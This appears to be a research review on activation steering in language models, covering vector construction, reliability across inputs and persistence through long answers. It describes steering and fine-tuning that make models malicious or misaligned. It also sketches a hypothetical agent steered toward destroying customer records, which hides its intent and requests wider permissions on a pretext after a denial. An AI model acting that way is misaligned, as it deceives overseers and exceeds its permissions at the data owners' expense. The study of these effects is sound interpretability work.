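# How long steering effects last in language models, and what that says about their objectives

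## Steering vectors and the question of lasting objectives

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations. Researchers add it to those activations while the model generates text, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Depending on the direction, its answers become more flattering, more hostile, or more likely to mention weddings. The technique took roughly its present form in 2023, and researchers now use it both to control models and to study how they represent traits such as honesty or malice.

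If a single direction can make a model malicious across unrelated topics, that direction might correspond to something the model is trying to bring about, or only to a manner of responding that the current text triggers and that ends when the text changes. How long a steering effect lasts and what it persists through can help distinguish these interpretations.

### How a model carries information forward

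A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters a stack of layers as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token, samples one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

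Information also moves between positions. At each layer, the attention mechanism computes two further vectors for every token: a value, which contains information, and a key, which serves as an index to it. The model stores both in the key-value cache. When it processes a later token, it forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes the values whose keys match best into the new token's residual stream. Beckmann and Butlin calculate in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, over 100 positions).

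The cache preserves the effects of steering. A vector added at layer 15 alters the residual stream there, which alters the keys and values cached at every higher layer. After the researcher stops adding the vector, later tokens still attend to these altered entries, as well as to the steered words that remain in the text. To separate the two effects, a researcher can discard the cache and run the unsteered model over the finished transcript, a procedure called pre-filling, which keeps the words but recomputes everything else.

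Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment to isolate the effect of the cache. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, had come to describe itself as a conscious entity. They kept the text the same and changed only the cached entries at the positions of the model's own past answers, by about 15% along a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". On twelve further questions, a judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the other character), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1. The difference must therefore have come from the cache. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary.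 It also does not establish how many turns the effect would last.

### Building a steering vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other at one layer. The vector, scaled by a coefficient, is then added to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

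One pair gives a noisy direction, because two prompts differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the answer letter that exhibits the behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. The subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts share. Writing a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations at the answer letter in the two versions, and n for the number of pairs, the steering vector is

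v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

and steering consists of replacing the residual stream h at the chosen layer by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose a toy model has only three numbers in its residual stream. The first pair of contrasting prompts gives activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 3), and the second gives (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The differences are (2, 0, −3) and (1, 0, −1), and their mean is the steering vector v = (1.5, 0, −2). On a new question, the model's residual stream is h = (1, 3, 2). Steering with α = 0.8 changes it to h + αv = (1, 3, 2) + (1.2, 0, −1.6) = (2.2, 3, 0.4). The middle number doesn't change because it was the same for both prompts in each pair. The stream's component along v rises from −1 to +1.

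Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales v to unit length before multiplying by the strength. In the example, v has length 2.5, so the push would have strength 2 under this convention. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also multiply by the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so the strength is a fraction of that average. If the h in the example had average length, the same push would have a strength of roughly 0.53.

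The researcher must also choose the layer and the token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13. They also found that large multipliers degraded the text, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, which is why most later studies report coherence, a score for whether steered text is still fluent, sensible and free of loops. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the single-pair method as adding its vector at one token position and the many-pair method as adding it at every position during generation. This difference matters a great deal for questions of duration, because a vector added at only one position can affect text a hundred tokens later only through the cache or the words already generated. If the effect fades even though the vector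 is added at every position, something other than the end of the steering must explain the fading.

The early results could hardly show fading, because the multiple-choice tests of Panickssery and colleagues measured only the probability of a single letter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering raised the probability of answers expressing a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63, but the probability of sycophantic answers fell from 0.63 to 0.60 under a vector meant to raise it. Effects vary by behaviour and, as a later section discusses, by input.

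### Trait directions and what fine-tuning does to them

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the construction of steering vectors for character traits and called the results persona vectors ("trait directions" is a plainer name). Given a trait's name and a written description, a language model writes instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions on which the two should produce different answers. The model under study then answers the questions under both sets of instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a version of this pipeline with twenty prompts and five phrasings of the instruction. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only answers above a threshold on both scores. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtracted the mean for the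 suppressed trait from the mean for the expressed one. The direction thus comes from whole passages that display the trait, whereas the older method used one answer letter.

Chen and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the invention of facts), with four more in supplementary work, from two open-weight models of seven and eight billion parameters. Adding a direction during generation brought out the trait. Their more important result concerned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset. They built datasets that induce unwanted traits, some of which looked harmless. Models trained on one that contained mistaken answers to mathematics problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invention. The distance a model moved along a trait direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it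 showed afterwards. Chen and colleagues could also rank datasets by their likely effect before training, by comparing how far the training answers and the model's own answers lay along the direction.

Prompting and fine-tuning change a model in quite different ways, yet both move it along the same directions, which is good evidence that the directions capture something real about character. Independent work supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, which makes the model malicious even on unrelated topics. They decomposed its activations into 2.1 million features and found that one, the "toxic persona", controlled the change most strongly. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data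 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report both effects in four open-weight models, with steering alone producing misalignment rates of up to 62%.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard protocol finds no steering direction for some traits, although a direction transferred from a related fine-tuned model can work. It concludes that a map describes a model's traits better than a set of sliders does.

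### From a few personas to what a model is trying to achieve

Many researchers draw a larger conclusion from these results. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general. The training data are evidence about which character is speaking, and the sort of character who would slip vulnerabilities into a customer's program would also wish people harm.

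Trait directions appear early enough in training to fit this account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from a public checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B taken 0.22% of the way through pre-training, and those directions still steered the finished chat model. The geometry of role vectors also partly fits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and found that 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the resulting vectors.

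But a space with few dimensions can still hold any number of personas. To conclude that there are only a few, one must also show that models settle into a few regions of the space and resist leaving them. Beckmann and Butlin defend that claim but call the evidence for it partial. Two findings from Lu and colleagues fit poorly with a strong version of it. Their persona dimensions explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers, and they write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default region. It is also puzzling that Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written texts about villains did not reliably produce misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

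Steering experiments mostly support claims about a model's dispositions, which are weaker than claims about its objectives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a "behavioral disposition", and *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) likewise describes steering as shifting dispositions such as honesty or refusal. The argument for objectives is that characters have goals, so if a direction determines which character the model plays, reading the direction should reveal those goals. Marks and colleagues do speak of the Assistant's goals and preferences, though they leave open whether all the agency in an AI system belongs to the character it plays. A later section considers whether anything links dispositions to objectives.

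### Dispositions and long-horizon objectives

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain contexts. A long-horizon objective is an outcome that a system keeps working towards over many steps, changing its methods when circumstances change. The two can look alike in a single answer, but they lead to different behaviour over a long task.

Suppose an agent, a model that issues commands to software and reads the results, is moving a company's customer records to a new server. The job takes 200 steps, and a researcher adds a malice direction at each one. At step 40, a customer sends a rude complaint. At step 60, the agent tries to delete a backup, and the system denies permission.

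If the direction has produced a malicious disposition, the reply to the customer will be nasty, because the complaint provokes it. The agent will copy files much as usual, since a file listing gives it little to react to. After the refusal at step 60, it will go on to whatever follows naturally from the text, probably the next batch of records. If the direction has instead installed the objective of destroying the records, the reply at step 40 may well be courteous, since a quarrel would attract attention. After the refusal at step 60, the agent will look for another way in, and it may ask for wider permissions at step 90 on a harmless pretext and try again at step 150. A judge who scored only the reply to the customer would therefore find more malice in the agent that has no plan.

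The hallmarks that *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes from psychology fit this contrast: weighing the consequences of actions, keeping behaviour consistent with the goal, and ignoring distractions. But they are hard to apply. An agent may fail to return to its target because it lost track of the task, which is why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) names limited capability as a confounder. An agent can also seem to have a lasting objective when it doesn't. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that, by a purely behavioural standard, an agent that wanders at random can count as pursuing any goal beyond its reach. Similarly, an agent that writes hostile notes and rereads them at each step may look persistent when it only has a disposition that the notes keep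 triggering.

### Three ways an effect can fail

A researcher might steer a model with a malice direction, hoping for an average trait score of 80 out of 100, and get 40 over a hundred long answers. That result could have three quite different explanations.

An average steering score of about 40 could have at least three explanations. The vector may have failed on some inputs, so that half the answers score 80 throughout and the other half score 0. It may even have moved some answers the wrong way, in which case the inputs are called anti-steerable. The effect may instead have weakened with length, so that every answer starts at 80 and falls steadily to 0 by its last sentence. Or the model may have worked against the vector, so that each answer scores 80 up to the middle, where the model writes that it has gone off track, apologises and returns to the question while the vector is still switched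 on.

The average is 40 in each case, so distinguishing the cases requires scores broken down by input and by position in the text. An effect that appears on only some inputs suggests that the direction is tied to certain contexts. An effect that fades steadily suggests either that the growing text outweighs the constant steering vector or that the text is becoming incoherent, so coherence needs a separate score. A sudden return to the task suggests that the model still represents what it was asked to do and can compare its output with that request.

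The discussion so far concerns vectors added while the model runs, and "fading" means something different for a trait acquired through fine-tuning. Adding a vector doesn't change the weights, so when the researcher stops adding it, its effects remain only in the cache and the transcript, and a new conversation starts without them. A fine-tuned trait is in the weights, so it is present from the first token of every new conversation, and removing it usually takes more training. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but a count of training examples can't be converted into tokens or turns.

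Fine-tuning can sometimes amount to steering. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple form of fine-tuning can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points along a trait direction, the fine-tuned model is a steered model in which the steering is always applied. Most fine-tuning can change much more, including how the model responds to particular inputs. A model can also depart from its trained character during a conversation, even though its weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted from the Assistant persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own processes, but kept to it when asked coding questions. The rate at which an added vector's effect decays therefore doesn't directly show how long a trained trait would last. Nor is a trained trait's durability evidence that the corresponding vector's effect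 will persist through a long answer.

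## Checking that a steering vector works across inputs

Before measuring how long a steering effect lasts, a researcher has to establish that the vector has the intended effect, and on which inputs.

### The procedure and its controls

The researcher first chooses which activations to contrast, such as those at a single answer letter or the average over whole answers that display a trait, and then splits the inputs into three separate sets. The first supplies the activations for the vector, the second is used to choose the layer and steering strength, and the third is held back for the final measurement. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, put 40%, 10% and 50% of each dataset into these sets. Separate sets matter because the researcher tries many combinations. With 32 layers and ten strengths there are 320, and the best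 of them will score well partly by chance on the inputs used to select it.

An unsteered run on the same inputs shows what the model would have done anyway. Some prompts bring out the target behaviour without steering. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper tends to get a formal answer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, removed all such pairs of prompt and concept before counting successes.

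A random vector of equal length tests whether the direction matters. Adding any sufficiently large vector disrupts a model, which may then write something that a judge scores as hostile or dishonest. The researcher therefore scales a random vector to the steering vector's length, adds it at the same layer, positions and strength, and repeats this with several random draws. Only the margin by which the steering vector beats these runs is evidence about its direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) added small random vectors at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, and measured how much they changed its output scores. Steering tended to work worst at the layers where this noise changed the output most, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 for five families of concepts, so a large change in output is poor evidence that a vector works. However,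 the random vectors were only 1% as long as the residual stream, so they can't replace a control at full steering strength.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with a one-line role instruction in the prompt for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. On average, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on impersonating public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters such as pirates and vegans (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify tendencies the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life.

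Those trait scores also need to be read alongside a coherence score. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. As they raised the strength, trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. (Strength curves can also differ between chat and tool-using agents, as a later section describes.) A model that repeats one insult for a page might well score highly for hostility, but that wouldn't show it had acquired a hostile character. Fan and colleagues therefore count an answer as a success only if it shows the target and answers the prompt coherently, and Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule in *Where Steering Signals Come From*.

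The counting rule may change which behaviours look steerable. Bas and Novak found formatting habits among the behaviours with the highest peak trait scores. Fan and colleagues, who also required coherence, found that surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15% depending on the model and method. Discourse habits, such as asking a clarifying question, reached 13% to 30%. The two studies used different models and targets, so the counting rule probably explains only part of the difference between their results.

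### Steerability slopes and reversed inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to systematically test how steering effects vary across inputs. They used 40 datasets, most of them drawn from questions a language model had written to probe the traits and opinions of other models. One dataset, on short-sightedness, contains questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question has one answer that exhibits the behaviour and one that doesn't.

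Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Tan and colleagues measured the model's preference on an input as

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that exhibits the behaviour and y⁻ is the other one. At m = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of y⁺ by about 2.7. They measured the mean preference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the mean preference were −0.5 at strength −1, 0.4 at strength 0 and 1.5 at strength 1, the slope would be (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.

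A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it works backwards. The slope doesn't measure where the line starts. With a slope of 1 and an unsteered preference of −5, the model still favours the other answer by 3.5 at the highest strength. Steerability therefore measures how far the preference moves, which may not be enough to change the answer.

When Tan and colleagues computed a slope for each input separately, they found a wide range of values in every dataset, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, which made them "anti-steerable". On the questions about short-sightedness, the slopes formed two clusters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues later found similar results in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). Steering at strength 1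 moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

An average can conceal this almost completely. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards honesty and tests it on 100 held-out questions. On 65 of them, the preference for the honest answer rises by 2. On the other 35, it falls by 1. The mean change is

(65 × 2 − 35 × 1)/100 = +0.95

which is more than six standard errors above zero, so the vector would easily pass a significance test. Yet on over a third of the questions, steering made the honest answer less likely. If the model started with a preference of +0.5 on one of those 35, its probability of choosing the honest answer over the dishonest one fell from 62% to 38%. A vector that raised the preference by 0.95 on every question would have exactly the same mean and no reversals. The share of reversed inputs has to appear next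 to the average for a reader to tell the two vectors apart.

The share of inputs on which steering reverses should also be compared with a baseline. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the answer that exhibits the behaviour, so a vector that only pushed the model towards the letter A would increase the behaviour on about half of the inputs and reduce it on the rest. If steering reverses on half of a dataset, the vector may have nothing to do with the behaviour it is named after.

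Tan and colleagues found that many vectors moved the preference further when a particular letter or word marked the intended answer, even though balancing the training data should have cancelled the letters out of the vector. "Yes" generally had an advantage over "No". Whether A or B had the advantage depended on the dataset. B did in one about accepting a change of goals, and A did in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias. Models also have a familiar tendency to favour certain options, which shifts the starting preference and which researchers can correct by recalibrating the scores. A steerability bias changes the slope, so recalibration doesn't remove it. In some datasets these biases accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation had no known source.

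### When the prompt changes

A long task keeps putting new text in front of the model, so a vector that works only under the prompt that produced it won't last. Tan and colleagues tested this by extracting a vector under one prompt and applying it under another. For the belief that no humans are watching, for example, they added a sentence telling the model that humans were or weren't watching it, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They then divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector extracted under the new prompt. A ratio of 1 means the vector lost nothing in the transfer.

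Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between slopes before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. But the average effect was smaller after the change, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviours the vector transferred badly. Transfer tended to be better where the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relation was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the ratio). Even a weak relation is awkward, because people usually steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

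These tests scored only the choice between two answer tokens. Tan and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that multiple-choice results generally agree with free-text results, but they name the format as a limitation. A vector could raise the probability of the right letter without affecting the paragraphs that follow.

### Geometric predictors

Braun and colleagues looked in the training pairs for the cause of the reversals. They measured how closely each pair's difference aligns with the steering vector, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

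The toy model in the previous section had the differences (2, 0, −3) and (1, 0, −1), whose mean is (1.5, 0, −2). Their cosines with the mean are 0.998 and 0.990, so the vector represents both pairs well. Suppose the differences had instead been (−1, 3, −2) and (4, −3, −2). The mean, and therefore the steering vector, would be the same, but the cosines would be only 0.27 and 0.74. The vector would raise the first number even though the first pair's difference lowers it. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement predicted both larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs.

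A related measure looks at the activations themselves. The researcher projects each one onto the line through the mean of the positive examples and the mean of the negative examples, which gives two sets of numbers, and computes

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two sets and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ = 4 and the sets hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ = 1 and they overlap heavily. Braun and colleagues found that a higher d′ also went with more reliable steering.

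Braun's (2025) thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built on the same experiments, rules out the simple explanation that bad vectors come from too few examples. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. A vector can therefore be stable and still steer badly, as do some role vectors discussed in a later section.

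Braun's explanation is that a constant vector is too simple a tool. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it suits a behaviour only if roughly the same shift leads from the negative answer to the positive one on every input. If honesty about facts and honesty about one's own abilities had different directions, the mean of the two might do little for either. But the evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and a carelessly written dataset would also scatter the activation differences. Tan and colleagues list small or low-quality datasets among the possible reasons some behaviours don't respond to steering.

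Bas and Novak seem to contradict these findings. Across 50 behaviours, they found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of positive and negative examples and the trait score under steering, and they conclude that separation doesn't predict success. But they measured separation as the raw difference between means, without dividing by the spread. A raw difference of 2 is large if the examples vary by 0.5 and small if they vary by 10. They also describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait expression, so it is unclear which they measured. Finally, Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed a preference, whereas Bas and Novak used the final trait score, which can be high because the model already showed the trait before steering.

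The two results are therefore compatible. Bas and Novak give good reason to distrust raw distance, especially since it shrank when they added training examples, even though steering improved. They did not test d′ or directional agreement. Computing both for their 50 behaviours would show whether these geometric measures also predict steering in free text, which matters more for trait directions than multiple-choice questions do.

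Billa used the logit lens to predict how large an effect steering would have. This established diagnostic applies the output step that normally follows the last layer to earlier layers, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Billa took sets of prompts with one-token answers and recorded how often the logit lens gave the right token at each layer. For 24 families of concepts with matched formats, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, a vector for continents could raise the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points, while vectors for odd and even numbers, for which the logit lens rarely gave the right token, typically changed it by less than one point.

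The output step is roughly linear, so adding a vector to the residual stream adds approximately the scores the vector would produce on its own. For example, adding a vector that decodes to "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely. Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a trained nonlinear probe can't recover the answer at a layer, the information isn't there yet and no steering method will work at that layer. If the probe succeeds where the logit lens fails, the information is present, but in a form that simple steering doesn't reach. This happened with geography in Gemma-2-2B, where the probe reached 100% and the logit lens 28% at their best layers. Simple steering should work only where the logit lens can recover the answer.

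The correlation nearly vanished (0.18, not significant) when Billa compared families with different formats and numbers of possible answers. No single token expresses malice, so the method doesn't carry over directly to trait directions. The choice of layer may not carry over either. Steering for factual concepts worked in late layers and did little in middle ones, whereas Tan and colleagues got their best results for traits at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2.

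### Where the activations come from

The predictors above take the method of collecting activations for granted. Ye and colleagues varied it and kept everything else fixed. They steered three models of seven to nine billion parameters towards 20 targets, which included mentioning particular things, adopting styles, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. The activations came from a prompt that asks for the behaviour, from an answer that shows it, or from both together. In each case they took either the last token's activation or the mean over all tokens. The average success rates varied by more than a factor of two:

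| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a steering vector was the moment just before the model starts to answer, and the worst was answers that visibly displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues infer that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, while text that already shows the behaviour mostly provides a record of what the model has done.

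Single-word tasks allow a cleaner test because the model has largely finished the task once the word appears. With antonyms, for example, activations read just before the model answers "small" to "big" steered far better than activations averaged over text that already contained "small". For the styles and other behaviours in the main comparison, information about what the model has written mixes with information about what it will write next, since a model halfway through an angry answer is also about to continue it. This would explain why averaging over prompt and answer works fairly well. Ye and colleagues took a direction from just before the behaviour and removed the component along it from those averages, and success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

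They also found a way to remove irrelevant information from the activations used for steering. To steer a model towards dogs, they gave it an instruction, some examples, and a final exchange that stops just before the word "dog". They then presented the final exchange alone and subtracted its activation from that of the full prompt, which removes whatever the question and the unfinished sentence contribute by themselves. In Gemma-2-9B, an average of these differences succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 60% for ordinary contrasting pairs and 29% for positive examples without contrast.

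Ye and colleagues report the best score from a search over layers and strengths, so the absolute figures are biased upward. When they chose the settings on separate validation questions, taking the vector from activations just before the answer still worked better than averaging activations over the answer. They acknowledge that Chen and colleagues, who compared sources for the vector on a few persona traits, reached a different conclusion.

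The findings of Ye and colleagues are also in tension with those of Braun and colleagues, who built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts ended with the answer letter and others stopped just before it, which is close to the contrast that Ye and colleagues consider decisive. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but none of the seven clearly steered better than the rest. One possible reason is that shifting a preference between two letters is easier than producing a readable answer in the right style, so many different vectors may suffice. Measuring both effects on the same vectors would settle the matter.

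If Ye and colleagues are right, the most effective vectors represent a behaviour the model is about to produce. This fits a disposition that the current text triggers better than it fits an aim at an outcome hundreds of steps away. However, they only targeted behaviours that a model can carry out within one answer, so their experiments could hardly have revealed a distant aim.

### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

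Fan and colleagues asked how early the success or failure of steering becomes visible inside the model. They generated 1.42 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models of about two to three billion parameters, two ways of building the vector and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 600 answers. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and method. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, steering went from no effect to incoherence with almost no working strengths in between.

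To predict the label, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write its first six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. Because the text is identical, any difference in activations comes from the vector. They measured the size of this difference, its alignment with the steering vector, and how it changed across tokens and layers. They then used a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict the label from these measurements.

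They scored the classifier by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels so that a common label can't dominate. Each F1 score combines the share of a label's cases that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. Macro-F1 was about 0.7 for concepts absent from the training data, and about 0.8 for training concepts on new prompts when the vector was a difference of means. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the predictive information. The direction in which the activations moved mattered more than the distance.

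The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of the successes for under-steering. Some of its accuracy may come from having the steering strength as an input, since incoherence becomes steadily more common as strength rises. Still, Fan and colleagues used its predictions to try the most promising strengths first, and found a working strength in about 98% of the cases where a full search found one, while generating only about 11% as many tokens.

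A single label for a whole answer doesn't show when an effect stops, because an answer that mentions machine learning once and one that keeps returning to it may both count as successes. The result does suggest that many failures are present from the beginning, so a low score at the end of an answer is evidence of fading only if the score at the start was higher.

### Failures of the vector, the behaviour and the input

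If a steering vector fails on some inputs but another vector for the same behaviour succeeds on them, the first vector is the cause of the failure. The improvement from 29% to 86% in Gemma is a clear example, since the model and targets stayed the same. Failures caused by a poor choice of layer or strength can likewise be fixed by changing the layer or strength.

If the failure persists across vectors and models, the behaviour itself is more likely to be the cause. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 after changes of prompt. They also searched all the layers again for the datasets that steered worst and almost always found that the same layer worked best, so the choice of layer did not explain the failures. But both models answered the same questions, and a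 badly written set of questions about power-seeking, for example, would fail in both however the models represent power-seeking. Finding out whether the behaviour or the dataset causes the failure would take at least two independently written datasets for the same behaviour.

Failures of the input are cases where a vector that works well on average has the opposite of its intended effect. They matter most when interpreting a trait direction as an objective, because an objective should influence every choice that bears on it. If a vector makes a model more power-seeking on 65 questions and less so on 35, it can't simply be increasing a desire for power. But it might be a poor estimate of a direction that would, so a researcher should try other activation sources before drawing conclusions about the model.

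Much about these reversals remains unexplained. Tan and colleagues don't know why a letter bias persists in balanced data, and in many datasets the letters account for little of the variation. The amount of variation within a dataset is only moderately similar across models (a correlation of 0.47), so the questions can't be the whole cause. Directional agreement, as Braun uses it, predicts how many inputs in a dataset will reverse, but not which ones. Fan and colleagues' classifier works on individual answers, but it groups those that moved the wrong way with those that didn't move.

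## Tracking the effect through one long answer

A steering vector can work on an input and still lose its effect halfway through the answer. To find out whether this happens, the researcher has to score the trait at successive points in the text and vary when they add the vector.

### Choosing positions and scoring by window

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common places to add a vector: every token of the prompt, only its last token, every token the model generates, and all of these together. A researcher can also steer only the first few generated tokens, or only at chosen points such as paragraph breaks.

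These schedules need very different steering strengths. With a Llama model, the experiments used strengths up to 80 at the last prompt token or at the generated tokens, but only up to 5 at all prompt tokens and up to 3 at all tokens. A fair comparison needs a strength tuned for each schedule, because a single strength would steer the model far too strongly under some schedules or barely at all under others.

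The researcher then divides each answer into windows, such as paragraphs or stretches of 100 tokens, and a judge model scores every window for the trait and for coherence. The average scores at each position form a curve, which the researcher compares with the curves for an unsteered model and for a model steered with a random vector.

Differences in length can distort such a curve. Suppose 60 of 100 steered answers are short and score 90 for the trait throughout, while the other 40 are long and score 50 throughout. The average is 74 until the short answers end and 50 after that, although the trait didn't weaken in any answer. Plotting only the answers that reach the last window avoids this.

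### A toy model of carry-over

Part of the trait at any point comes from the vector the researcher is still adding, and part comes from what earlier steering left behind. A toy model separates the two:

x(t+1) = c·x(t) + b

Here x(t) is the strength of the trait at step t, c is the share of it that carries over to the next step, and b is the amount the vector adds at each step. Real language models don't follow this equation, but it helps in interpreting the curves.

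With c = 0.9 and b = 8, a trait that starts at 0 reaches 42 after 7 steps and 70 after 20, and settles at b/(1 − c) = 80. If the researcher then stops steering, b becomes 0 and the trait loses a tenth of its strength at each step, so it halves in ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 steps. With c = 0.99, halving would take about 69 steps.

In this model, a constant push makes the trait rise and then stay level. So if a measured score falls while the steering continues, c or b must be changing.

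A researcher also can't infer c from a level curve. A trait with c = 0 and b = 80 settles at 80 too, but the whole effect comes from the latest push and vanishes one step after the steering stops. To distinguish this case from the one with c = 0.9, the researcher has to switch the vector off partway through the answer and keep scoring.

The decay model doesn't account for the possibility that a single early word commits a language model to a whole course of action, after which the trait may not decay at all.

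### Steering only the beginning

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested how much of a steering effect remains when steering stops almost immediately. Their method, prefix steering, adds an existing vector at only the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They compared this with steering throughout the answer in four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving it in plain text.

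Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering, with a smaller drop in the models' accuracy on general or mathematical questions. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one but somewhat lower accuracy, and full steering gave the strongest control in some settings.

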